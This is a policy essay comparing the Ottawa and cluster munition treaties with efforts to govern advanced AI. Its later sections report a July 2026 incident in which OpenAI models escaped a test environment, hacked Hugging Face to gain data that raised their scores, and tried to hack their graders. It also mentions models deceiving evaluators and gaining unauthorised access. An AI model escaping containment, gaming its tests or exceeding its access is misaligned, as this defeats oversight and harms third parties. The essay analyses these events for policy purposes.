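In 1994, President Bill Clinton called for the elimination of anti-personnel mines. But on 17 September 1997, the day before delegates in Oslo adopted the treaty, he announced that the United States would not sign it. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on International Efforts To Eliminate Landmines and an Exchange With Reporters*, began by citing more than 25,000 victims a year, a figure close to the ICRC's estimate.

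American negotiators asked for time to find alternatives to anti-personnel mines, until 2006 in Korea. They also asked for an exemption for their anti-tank systems. The treaty allows anti-tank mines, but the American systems also scattered anti-personnel mines to stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines by hand. Neither request won enough support in Oslo.

In Korea, 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced about a million North Korean soldiers, 27 miles from Seoul, a city of more than 10 million people. The White House fact sheet *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) explains that existing minefields, and more mines laid once fighting began, would slow an advance until air power and reinforcements arrived. Fences and signs marked the existing minefields, and South Korean troops watched them. Any American mines outside such areas would self-destruct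 within 15 days.

Clinton accepted the casualty figures but denied that these mines had contributed to them. He said that nobody lived along the border strip, and that of the thousands of self-destructing mines the United States had tested, all but one had destroyed themselves on time, and that one was an hour late. His point about the fenced border minefields is more convincing than his point about the tests, because M85 submunitions later did well on a test range but failed several times as often in Lebanon.

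Supporters of the Korean minefields estimated that an invasion would kill 6,000 more people without them, according to a newspaper article that RFE/RL summarised at the time. Suppose that is right, and that the minefields kill ten civilians a year in peacetime (a figure chosen for illustration). They then save more lives than they cost if the yearly chance of invasion is higher than:

10 / 6,000 ≈ 0.17%

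That is about one in 600. If the mines would save only 600 lives, the chance has to be above one in 60. Better casualty records would make the figure of ten more accurate, but not the estimates of lives saved or of the risk of war. The calculation also leaves out people who would be killed after an invasion by mines laid during it.

Campaigners therefore had to challenge the military estimate as well. Human Rights Watch searched the US military's archives in 1997 and concluded that anti-personnel mines were not essential to defending Korea or protecting American soldiers. Blagden's study for the ICRC had already described Chinese infantry attacking through minefields there. But a senior South Korean official called mines a "powerful deterrent" in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire*. That claim is very hard to test, because the absence of another North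 Korean invasion is consistent with both positions.

Clinton ordered the Pentagon to have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006. In 2014 the Obama administration adopted the treaty's rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula, and according to the Stimson Center it was still looking for a solution there. The delay American negotiators had wanted in Oslo would have ended eight years earlier. A binding deadline might have made the Pentagon try harder, but delegates had good reason to doubt that the United States would meet it.

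### Russia, China and other states outside the treaties

Russia told the United Nations in November 2020 that it shared the mine ban treaty's goals but considered mines an effective way to secure its borders. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Russian Federation* reports that Russia also doubted whether the treaty could make its members comply. Three years earlier, Russia had said it might join one day, so its position hardened before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

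Russia had also cited the cost of destroying its stockpile within the four years that the treaty allows. It held 26.5 million anti-personnel mines in 2004, so it would have had to destroy 6.6 million a year. But it had already disposed of about 19.5 million since 2000, or at least four million a year, so cost alone was probably not decisive. By then, Russian forces had been using mines in Chechnya for years to stop what Russia described as the movement of weapons, drugs and terrorists.

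China's delegate told the United Nations that China "fully shares" the humanitarian concerns about mines (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2007), but China keeps some minefields for defence, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). Israel has told the United Nations that it must keep mines because of threats along its borders.

Governments outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions give similar reasons. China cites its "national defence needs", according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Russia regards cluster munitions as legitimate weapons despite the humanitarian risks, according to the Monitor's cluster munition profile, *Russian Federation*.

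Even a country with many mine victims could put defence first. Iran's delegate told a UN committee in November 1996 that millions of mines affected his country and that it supported a draft resolution on a ban in principle. But he wanted the text to accept "responsible use" until a ban was in force or alternatives existed (United Nations, 1996).

### The states that left

Between June and August 2025, five European members gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Poland was the last of the five to leave, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, arguing that it could not safely give up an effective weapon that Russia was using in Ukraine.

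| State | Treaty | Step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Gave notice in September 2024 | Left in March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | Gave notice on 27 June 2025 | Left in December 2025 |
| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | Gave notice in summer 2025 | Left in early 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | Gave notice in August 2025 | Left on 20 February 2026 |
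| Ukraine | Mine Ban Treaty | Announced a suspension in July 2025 | Still a member |

The Mine Ban Treaty had 166 members before five withdrew. Lebanon also joined, so MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports 162. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 members of the cluster munitions treaty, but this probably includes about a dozen states that have signed without ratifying.

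Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that is at war when the six-month withdrawal period ends remains a member until the war is over. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on 29 June 2025 proposing withdrawal, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine exits global mine ban for self-defense reasons* reported as an exit. In July, instead of withdrawing, Ukraine told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

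The treaty has no provision for suspension. It forbids mines "under any circumstances", a phrase drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and allows no reservations, as an editor of Landmine Monitor explained in UNOG Newsroom's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025). In December 2025 the members rejected Ukraine's suspension of the treaty at a meeting Ukraine did not attend.

Ukraine had stopped meeting some of its obligations before it claimed to suspend them. In November 2024 a Ukrainian defence official said that destroying the country's Soviet-era stockpile was "currently not possible" (Taipei Times, 2024). The United States announced that month it would supply more mines. UN News (2025) mentions signs that Ukrainian forces used mines in 2024 and 2025, apparently dropping some from drones.

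The rule against leaving during a war is meant to hold states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while still at peace. Russia's other neighbours could see what happened to Ukraine's attempt, although nobody has shown that the rule influenced them.

### The argument over withdrawal

Finland's government said its security had "deteriorated fundamentally" and that Russia was a long-term threat to Europe, according to The National (2025). It promised that Finnish forces would not use mines in "normal conditions", which implies that it accepted mines are dangerous. Like the other four governments, it gave security as its main reason for leaving the landmine ban, not doubts about the casualty figures.

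The best argument for leaving the treaty is that it restrains only the defender. Russia can lay mines in an invasion, while a smaller neighbour that complies with the treaty can't use them to slow the attack. Global Rift reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry said mass use of mines since 2022 had given "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". A defender can also record where it lays mines on its own territory, and has a strong reason to clear them later.

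But Russia had never belonged to the treaty, and all five governments knew this when they joined, Finland as recently as 2012. After 2022 they raised their estimate of the risk of invasion, and a government that considers the risk high enough can reach the opposite decision from the same casualty figures.

Campaigners replied that these governments were underestimating the harm to their own people. Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that people in Finland and Poland still ask the authorities to clear mines and other explosives more than 80 years after the Second World War. Lech Wałęsa, a former president of Poland, was among the 101 Nobel laureates who warned against withdrawal.

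Finland plans to buy a million anti-personnel mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028, according to Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*. It finished destroying a stockpile of the same size in 2015. Overton (2026), in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, warned that the purchase would endanger civilians and weaken humanitarian protections. How many people it endangers depends on whether and where soldiers lay the mines. Mines in storage threaten hardly anyone, but in a war commanders may not have time to fence and map minefields properly.

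The ICRC still disputes the military value of mines, citing the minefields around Baghdad as an example of how quickly an army can get through them. But those minefields protected an army that had lost control of the air. The war in Ukraine is a better comparison for Finland or Poland, and there deep Russian minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive in the south.

Much of that obstacle consisted of anti-tank mines, which treaty members may keep. Finland and its neighbours therefore need to show how much anti-personnel mines add to anti-tank mines. General Beach applied this test in 1995. In public, the withdrawing governments mostly cite the threat from Russia, but a greater threat is not by itself evidence that anti-personnel mines would help much.

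Other governments facing danger stayed in the treaty or joined it. Norway has stayed in, although its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is about 1,300. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict on its own territory, as NPA's *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) notes. Lebanon's army may have had less use for mines than Finland's, but the country had at least as much reason to fear an invasion.

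### Whether stigma still restrains non-members

Supporters of the ban have long argued that it makes mines shameful even for states that never signed. The United States provides the best evidence. Abramson writes that after 1997 the United States used anti-personnel mines in only one incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It produced no new ones and transferred none that the treaty prohibits until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Even then, the Biden administration called the transfer a "limited exception" to its policy.

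The United States may have given up little through this restraint. American doctrine already treated mines as a minor system in 1993, and since then American forces have mostly fought wars in which they were advancing or hunting insurgents, so they have had little need for defensive minefields. The United States relaxed the policy when the need seemed greater, in Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded the restrictions of 2022. His memo lifted the geographic limits on use and let combatant commanders decide when to deploy "non-persistent" mines, which stop working after a time.

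Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) reports that Russia and Myanmar, two other non-members, used anti-personnel mines extensively in the conflicts it covers. In 1994, Russia announced a moratorium on exporting mines that were undetectable or could not self-destruct, and officials said in 2009 that they still observed it. But a UN panel found in 2021 that Russian military contractors had brought anti-personnel mines into Libya.

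Cluster munitions show a similar pattern. Russia has used at least six types in Ukraine, Ukraine has also used them, and Hezbollah fired them into Israel in March 2026. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, according to Justicia y Paz's *Municiones en racimo* (2026). China says it has never used them.

Votes at the United Nations are weaker evidence of stigma. Cambodianess' *Cambodia Co-Drafts UN Resolution Urging Global Action on Anti-Personnel Mines* reports that 159 states supported a resolution on the mine ban in December 2025. The treaty had 166 members at the time, so the total is a poor measure of support among states outside it. China voted for this annual resolution every year from 2005 to 2021, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, but did not give up its own mines.

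Members have not punished the withdrawals severely. Their joint report in December 2025 expressed "regret", which New Zealand, also speaking for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, criticized as too weak. Some other delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns.

The limits that non-members have kept longest apply mainly to mines that stay active for years. China has made only self-destructing and self-deactivating mines since 1997, and Hegseth's memo gave commanders discretion over non-persistent ones. These limits are closer to the CCW's 1996 rules, which China, Russia and the United States all accepted, than to the total ban. The Ottawa campaign may have made those rules easier to keep, but Russia's export moratorium was in place three years before the treaty.

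## What the two bans suggest about AI warning shots

Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that without "very strong evidence of danger" there would be a fair amount of incentive to keep developing AI, especially if the United States and China were nearly tied. Many people who work on AI governance expect a warning shot, an incident plainly caused by AI, to supply that evidence. They reason that governments put off dealing with extreme risks because the risks seem abstract. A warning shot would make the danger concrete, and governments that saw a shared threat would agree on limits. They usually cite the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986 as a precedent. Within five months, states adopted two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected.

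### Preparing for a warning shot or relying on one

Some of these people want to prepare by setting up ways to detect incidents, drafting policies and getting to know the officials who would have to act. They think news coverage in the first two or three days largely determines whether the public sees an incident as one company's mistake or a general problem, so they want an explanation and a specific request ready before anything happens.

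Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think it is a mistake to count on such events, and callous to hope for them. They expect a disaster to cause confusion. Suppose an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment kills patients in several hospitals. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest. These campaigners think an event changes minds only if people already understand the danger well enough to recognise it.

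Both groups recommend much of the same groundwork, but they differ over whether to hold some proposals back until a crisis makes them acceptable. The two weapons bans suggest it is better to argue for proposals early. British charities had campaigned against mines for more than three years before Diana joined them, and Norway's coalition government had promised to work for a ban on cluster bombs nine months before the war in Lebanon.

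Others, who want an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly everything), doubt that a useful warning shot will come. They argue that the event has to be likely, sudden and unexpected, early enough to leave time for a response, and visceral enough to make an impression. People must also blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and a workable policy must be ready. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would be visceral, but investigators might never establish that AI was involved, and the public would want AI to help find a vaccine. After a cyberattack on a water or power system, the obvious response would be to buy AI defences.

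Mines would have failed this test, because the injuries built up over decades and did not surprise people who lived near minefields. Mines were banned anyway, so suddenness is evidently not essential if somebody counts the victims. The condition that people turn against the technology looks sounder, because harm does not always have that effect. The war that filled Ukraine with mines also led five European governments to conclude that they might need mines themselves.

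### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gave both groups something to argue about. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, in an environment it described as highly isolated. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in the service they used to download approved software. They used the flaw to break into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test. They broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher.

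Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on the dangers of superintelligence, called this "a warning shot to not make them smarter" and said that heeding it would probably take global collaboration (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). By late August, OpenAI was also using the phrase "warning shot" (Muncaster, *OpenAI*, 2026).

Other experts disputed that reading at once. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, said in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had cheated on a task it was given, not gone rogue. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that the same abilities help defenders, and that OpenAI, which was preparing to go public, gains when investors hear how powerful its models are.

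Experts differed over whether to blame the models or how they were tested, much as soldiers and surgeons had disagreed over whether to blame a mine's design or its use. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for deception, was more worried about the models. He asked what to expect of much more powerful ones if developers could not contain these. Both points can be right. A sealed test would have prevented this break-in, but the models would still have been disposed to attack a company unrelated to their task.

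The incident influenced at least one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons why developers should slow down, the incident and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, leaders of other large AI companies backed the call within days.

Its influence on governments is less clear. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was already planning in September to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to broker a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). When his office set out the plan in November, it cited the pace of AI development, talks with company leaders and a recent cyberattack on a British government department, but not Hugging Face.

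By early December 2026, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, no treaty had followed. That is too soon to call the warning shot a failure. At the same point after the ceasefire in Lebanon, Norway had announced a conference on cluster munitions, but states had not yet agreed on the Oslo Declaration.

### Five conditions for an agreement

Researchers who compared Chernobyl with other crises have proposed five conditions that make an international agreement more likely: an institution able to draft one already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests align, and a solution is ready.

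Their cases illustrate how each condition might matter. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to reforms in the United States but no treaty, because other countries saw it as an American problem. Radiation from Chernobyl spread across Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could draft conventions that both sides in the Cold War trusted. When scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations already had a forum for the issue and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. After COVID-19, governments argued over the origin of the virus and took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which the United States did not join.

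The two weapons bans provide a further test.

| Condition | Anti-personnel mines | Cluster munitions | Advanced AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | The CCW, which could not agree on a ban | The CCW again | No equivalent of the atomic energy agency |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, often only if a company discloses it |
| Harm across borders | Mostly local | Mostly local | Likely in the extreme cases |
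| Political alignment | Among willing states | Among willing states | Weak between the United States and China |
| Ready solution | A total ban | A ban, with the mine treaty as a model | Several competing proposals |

States made both treaties without meeting the first and third conditions. Organisations other than the CCW did much of what the atomic energy agency had done after Chernobyl. The ICRC and the United Nations office in Tyre supplied technical evidence that governments trusted, and Canada and Norway invited the delegations. A group that hopes to use an AI incident therefore needs someone to investigate it and someone to call a meeting, but neither has to belong to the body officially in charge.

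Harm did not have to cross borders to prompt the bans, because governments acted to protect people in other countries. A mine in Angola did not threaten a Canadian in Ottawa. It also helped that many of the states that joined hardly needed the weapons they gave up.

The campaigns had both clear attribution and a ready proposal. Nobody doubted what had injured the patients in the ICRC's hospitals, and campaigners could state their demand in one sentence. Whether there was political alignment depends on which states we count. Every treaty has the support of the states that sign it, so this condition explains little unless we specify which states must agree.

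The two failed conditions, shared harm and a forum that rivals trust, may still matter for AI. The superpowers joined the Chernobyl conventions and the ozone treaty but not the weapons bans. The conditions could therefore be unnecessary for a treaty among willing states but necessary for one that includes the United States and China, though a handful of famous cases is not enough evidence to settle this.

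### Injuries that recur and a disaster that has not happened

Mine injuries recur in the same few patterns, so surgeons could count them and sceptics could check the counts against those from another ward. The most serious AI risks, such as people permanently losing control of a system, have produced no such series of cases. By the time there were enough cases to calculate an average, the harm a treaty was meant to prevent would already have happened.

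People who warn of these risks therefore have to extrapolate from smaller events. Amodei concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast depends on how fast the models' abilities grow and on whether developers correct the faults first. Good incident records could show whether the faults are becoming rarer, but not how much damage a future system might do.

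States have acted on a forecast of harm before, when they banned blinding lasers. But the injury was easy to imagine, and armies were giving up a weapon they had never relied on. Limits on advanced AI would require companies and governments to give up far more.

Causes are also harder to establish. A surgeon could often tell from the position of the wounds that a buried mine had caused them. Hugging Face could tell that the attack on it was unusually automated, but it reported the incident to the police without knowing who was responsible. The public found out only when OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face had announced the attack. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham could say only that the speed and nature of the attack on the British department suggested AI tools. Human hackers also automate their work, so an attack's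 speed is weak evidence that AI was involved.

Investigators often could not tell who had laid a mine either. That mattered less, because to support a ban on the weapon they needed to know only that a mine had caused the injury.

### What an AI wound record would contain

The ICRC staff who recorded wounds neither made nor used the weapons. An equivalent record for AI might look like this:

| ICRC wound record | Possible AI equivalent |
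|---|---|
| Cause of injury | The model and version, its instructions, and which safeguards were on |
| Delay before admission | How long the model acted before someone noticed, and who noticed |
| Size of the wounds | The systems it entered and what it took or changed |
| Operations, blood and days in hospital | The work and money needed to repair the damage |
| Loss of one or both legs | Damage that nobody can reverse |
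| Patients hurt by other weapons | Similar incidents that people or ordinary software caused |

Investigators would also need to know how often the model had run without trouble, because ten break-ins in a hundred runs would justify a different policy from ten in a billion. The ICRC had no such figure for mines, so its records could show how severe the injuries were but not how likely people were to be injured.

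Some of the work of grading severity has been done. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes five levels for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system. The line between the third and fourth levels depends on whether people can still reverse the incident. At level 3, several warning signs may appear together, but operators can intervene. At level 4, the system may be concealing its actions and working against its safeguards, and real harm may have occurred. A scale like this is useful only if someone outside the company learns of the incidents.

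Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on press reports. They can show which kinds of harm reach the news, but they seldom include the technical details listed above, and they miss incidents that companies keep private. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company "for a while". Anthropic learned that one of its models had gained unauthorised access only when the model emailed a researcher.

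OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose what its models had done, because California and New York require large AI companies to report only critical safety incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

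A threshold like that would have excluded nearly every mine injury from the record. In the Mozambican households surveyed in the 1990s, the average blast killed or wounded fewer than three people. The case against mines came from adding up thousands of events that were each too small to look like a catastrophe.

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, the public still did not know how long the agents had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. Some of this came out in August, when METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation and OpenAI revealed that unauthorised message boards had been central to the breach. By September, Amodei could describe agents that sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the software that graded them. This was one well-documented case, and to build a record like the ICRC's, investigators would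 have to document minor incidents as thoroughly.

### Test results and behaviour in use

The M85 submunition failed about 1 per cent of the time on a Norwegian test range and probably 5 to 10 per cent of the time in Lebanon. AI systems might also fail more often in daily use than in evaluations. There are reasons for and against drawing that inference from a different technology.

In both cases the test covers a small part of the conditions that matter. Norway's gunners tried one kind of ground, and AI developers cannot try every instruction that a user might give. Even a perfect result leaves room for failures. If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.03 per cent, since a model with that rate would pass all the trials about one time in 20:

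(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 5%

At that rate, a million uses a day would produce about 300 failures a day:

1,000,000 × 0.0003 = 300

These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that daily use resembles the test. There is a further reason to doubt that with AI, because models in research settings have deceived their evaluators, as Mariami Tkeshelashvili, one of the researchers behind the five severity levels, told IST. A submunition behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham in November that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

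The Hugging Face incident does not show the kind of gap between testing and real use that the M85 did, though. The models misbehaved during the test, after OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards, so the test was in one respect harsher than ordinary use. Developers can also correct a model after release, which is not possible with a submunition after it has been fired. A proper comparison would require measuring the same behaviour in the same way before and after release.

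The Convention on Cluster Munitions avoided the problem by judging a weapon's design instead of its test results. Similarly, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that restricts the scale of AI training, which inspectors could check without predicting how the resulting model will behave. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. His rule is closer to the old 1 per cent standard, because it depends on the quality of the tests. But a limit on scale might allow a small model that is dangerous or block a large one that is harmless.

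### A treaty without the leading developers

Both bans came into force without the United States, Russia or China. They could still make some people safer, because each state that joined gave up its own mines or cluster munitions. That reduced the danger to people living where its army might have used them, whatever those three countries did.

Advanced AI differs from landmines and cluster munitions in that a few companies, most of them American, build the most capable models, and Chinese developers trail them. If a hundred other states banned dangerous training, they would hardly affect it, because so little of it happens on their territory. They would also still be exposed to the results, since a system that reaches the internet can do damage in any country.

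Such a treaty might still have some force. Its members could ban the sale of models that broke its rules, or require incident reports as a condition of entering their markets. Stigma alone would probably achieve less, judging by the American record on mines, and governments that host leading AI companies already see a great deal at stake in AI.

The Ottawa approach suits autonomous weapons better, because a state can renounce them for its own army. CCW members have discussed these weapons for more than ten years. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 42 members declared in September 2025 that they were ready to move towards negotiations. Finland was one of the 42, even though it had given notice that summer that it would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Other members thought existing law was enough. The CCW experts' mandate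 runs out at the end of 2026. Bruun and colleagues note that states could then take the subject outside the United Nations, as they did with mines and cluster munitions, though most still preferred the CCW.

For the most capable general models, Scher and colleagues propose starting with the states that matter most. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the dangerous work while people kept access to current, safe AI. The two governments do not trust each other, so the plan relies heavily on verification.

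Amodei also wants global coordination, but as the last and hardest of three steps. In the first, each leading company gives outside evaluators employee-level access, which Anthropic has committed to do. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Meanwhile, he argues, the United States has other ways to restrain China. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists three bills that Amodei supports for this purpose, including one on chip security. Mowshowitz also supports the bills, but considers the safety standard that Anthropic holds up as an example "woefully inadequate".

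The two plans differ over whether to bind a rival or stay ahead of it. Finland left the Mine Ban Treaty because it feared that the ban restricted Finland but not Russia. Amodei has a similar worry about halting AI development, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Effective verification would address that fear. The two weapons bans offer little guidance on verification, since neither had to reassure rival great powers that the other side was complying.

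Anthropic has meanwhile shown a little restraint. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead, so the delay is a real loss if competitors keep working.

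National restraint on weapons went further than Anthropic's delay. Norway's moratorium on its submunition shells gave it a reason to seek a treaty and made its demand for one credible. Anthropic says it will wait longer if its safety standard is not met by January, but it sets that standard and judges whether it has met it, and a company cannot bring states into treaty negotiations.

Britain can, and its proposed Manchester Compact is the most prominent attempt by a government so far. The Prime Minister's Office lists four "guardrails" that Burnham wants countries to accept:

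- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second would do the most to create the missing incident records, especially if it covered small incidents too. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

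Britain's choice of the G20 keeps the United States and China in the talks, but the G20 works by consensus, which also made agreement difficult in the CCW. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies among the obstacles.

Britain's plan for AI also reverses the order in which the weapons bans developed. Belgium outlawed mines and cluster munitions at home before there was a treaty on either, so campaigners could point to a working law. Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, Britain will have no such law to offer other countries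 as a model.
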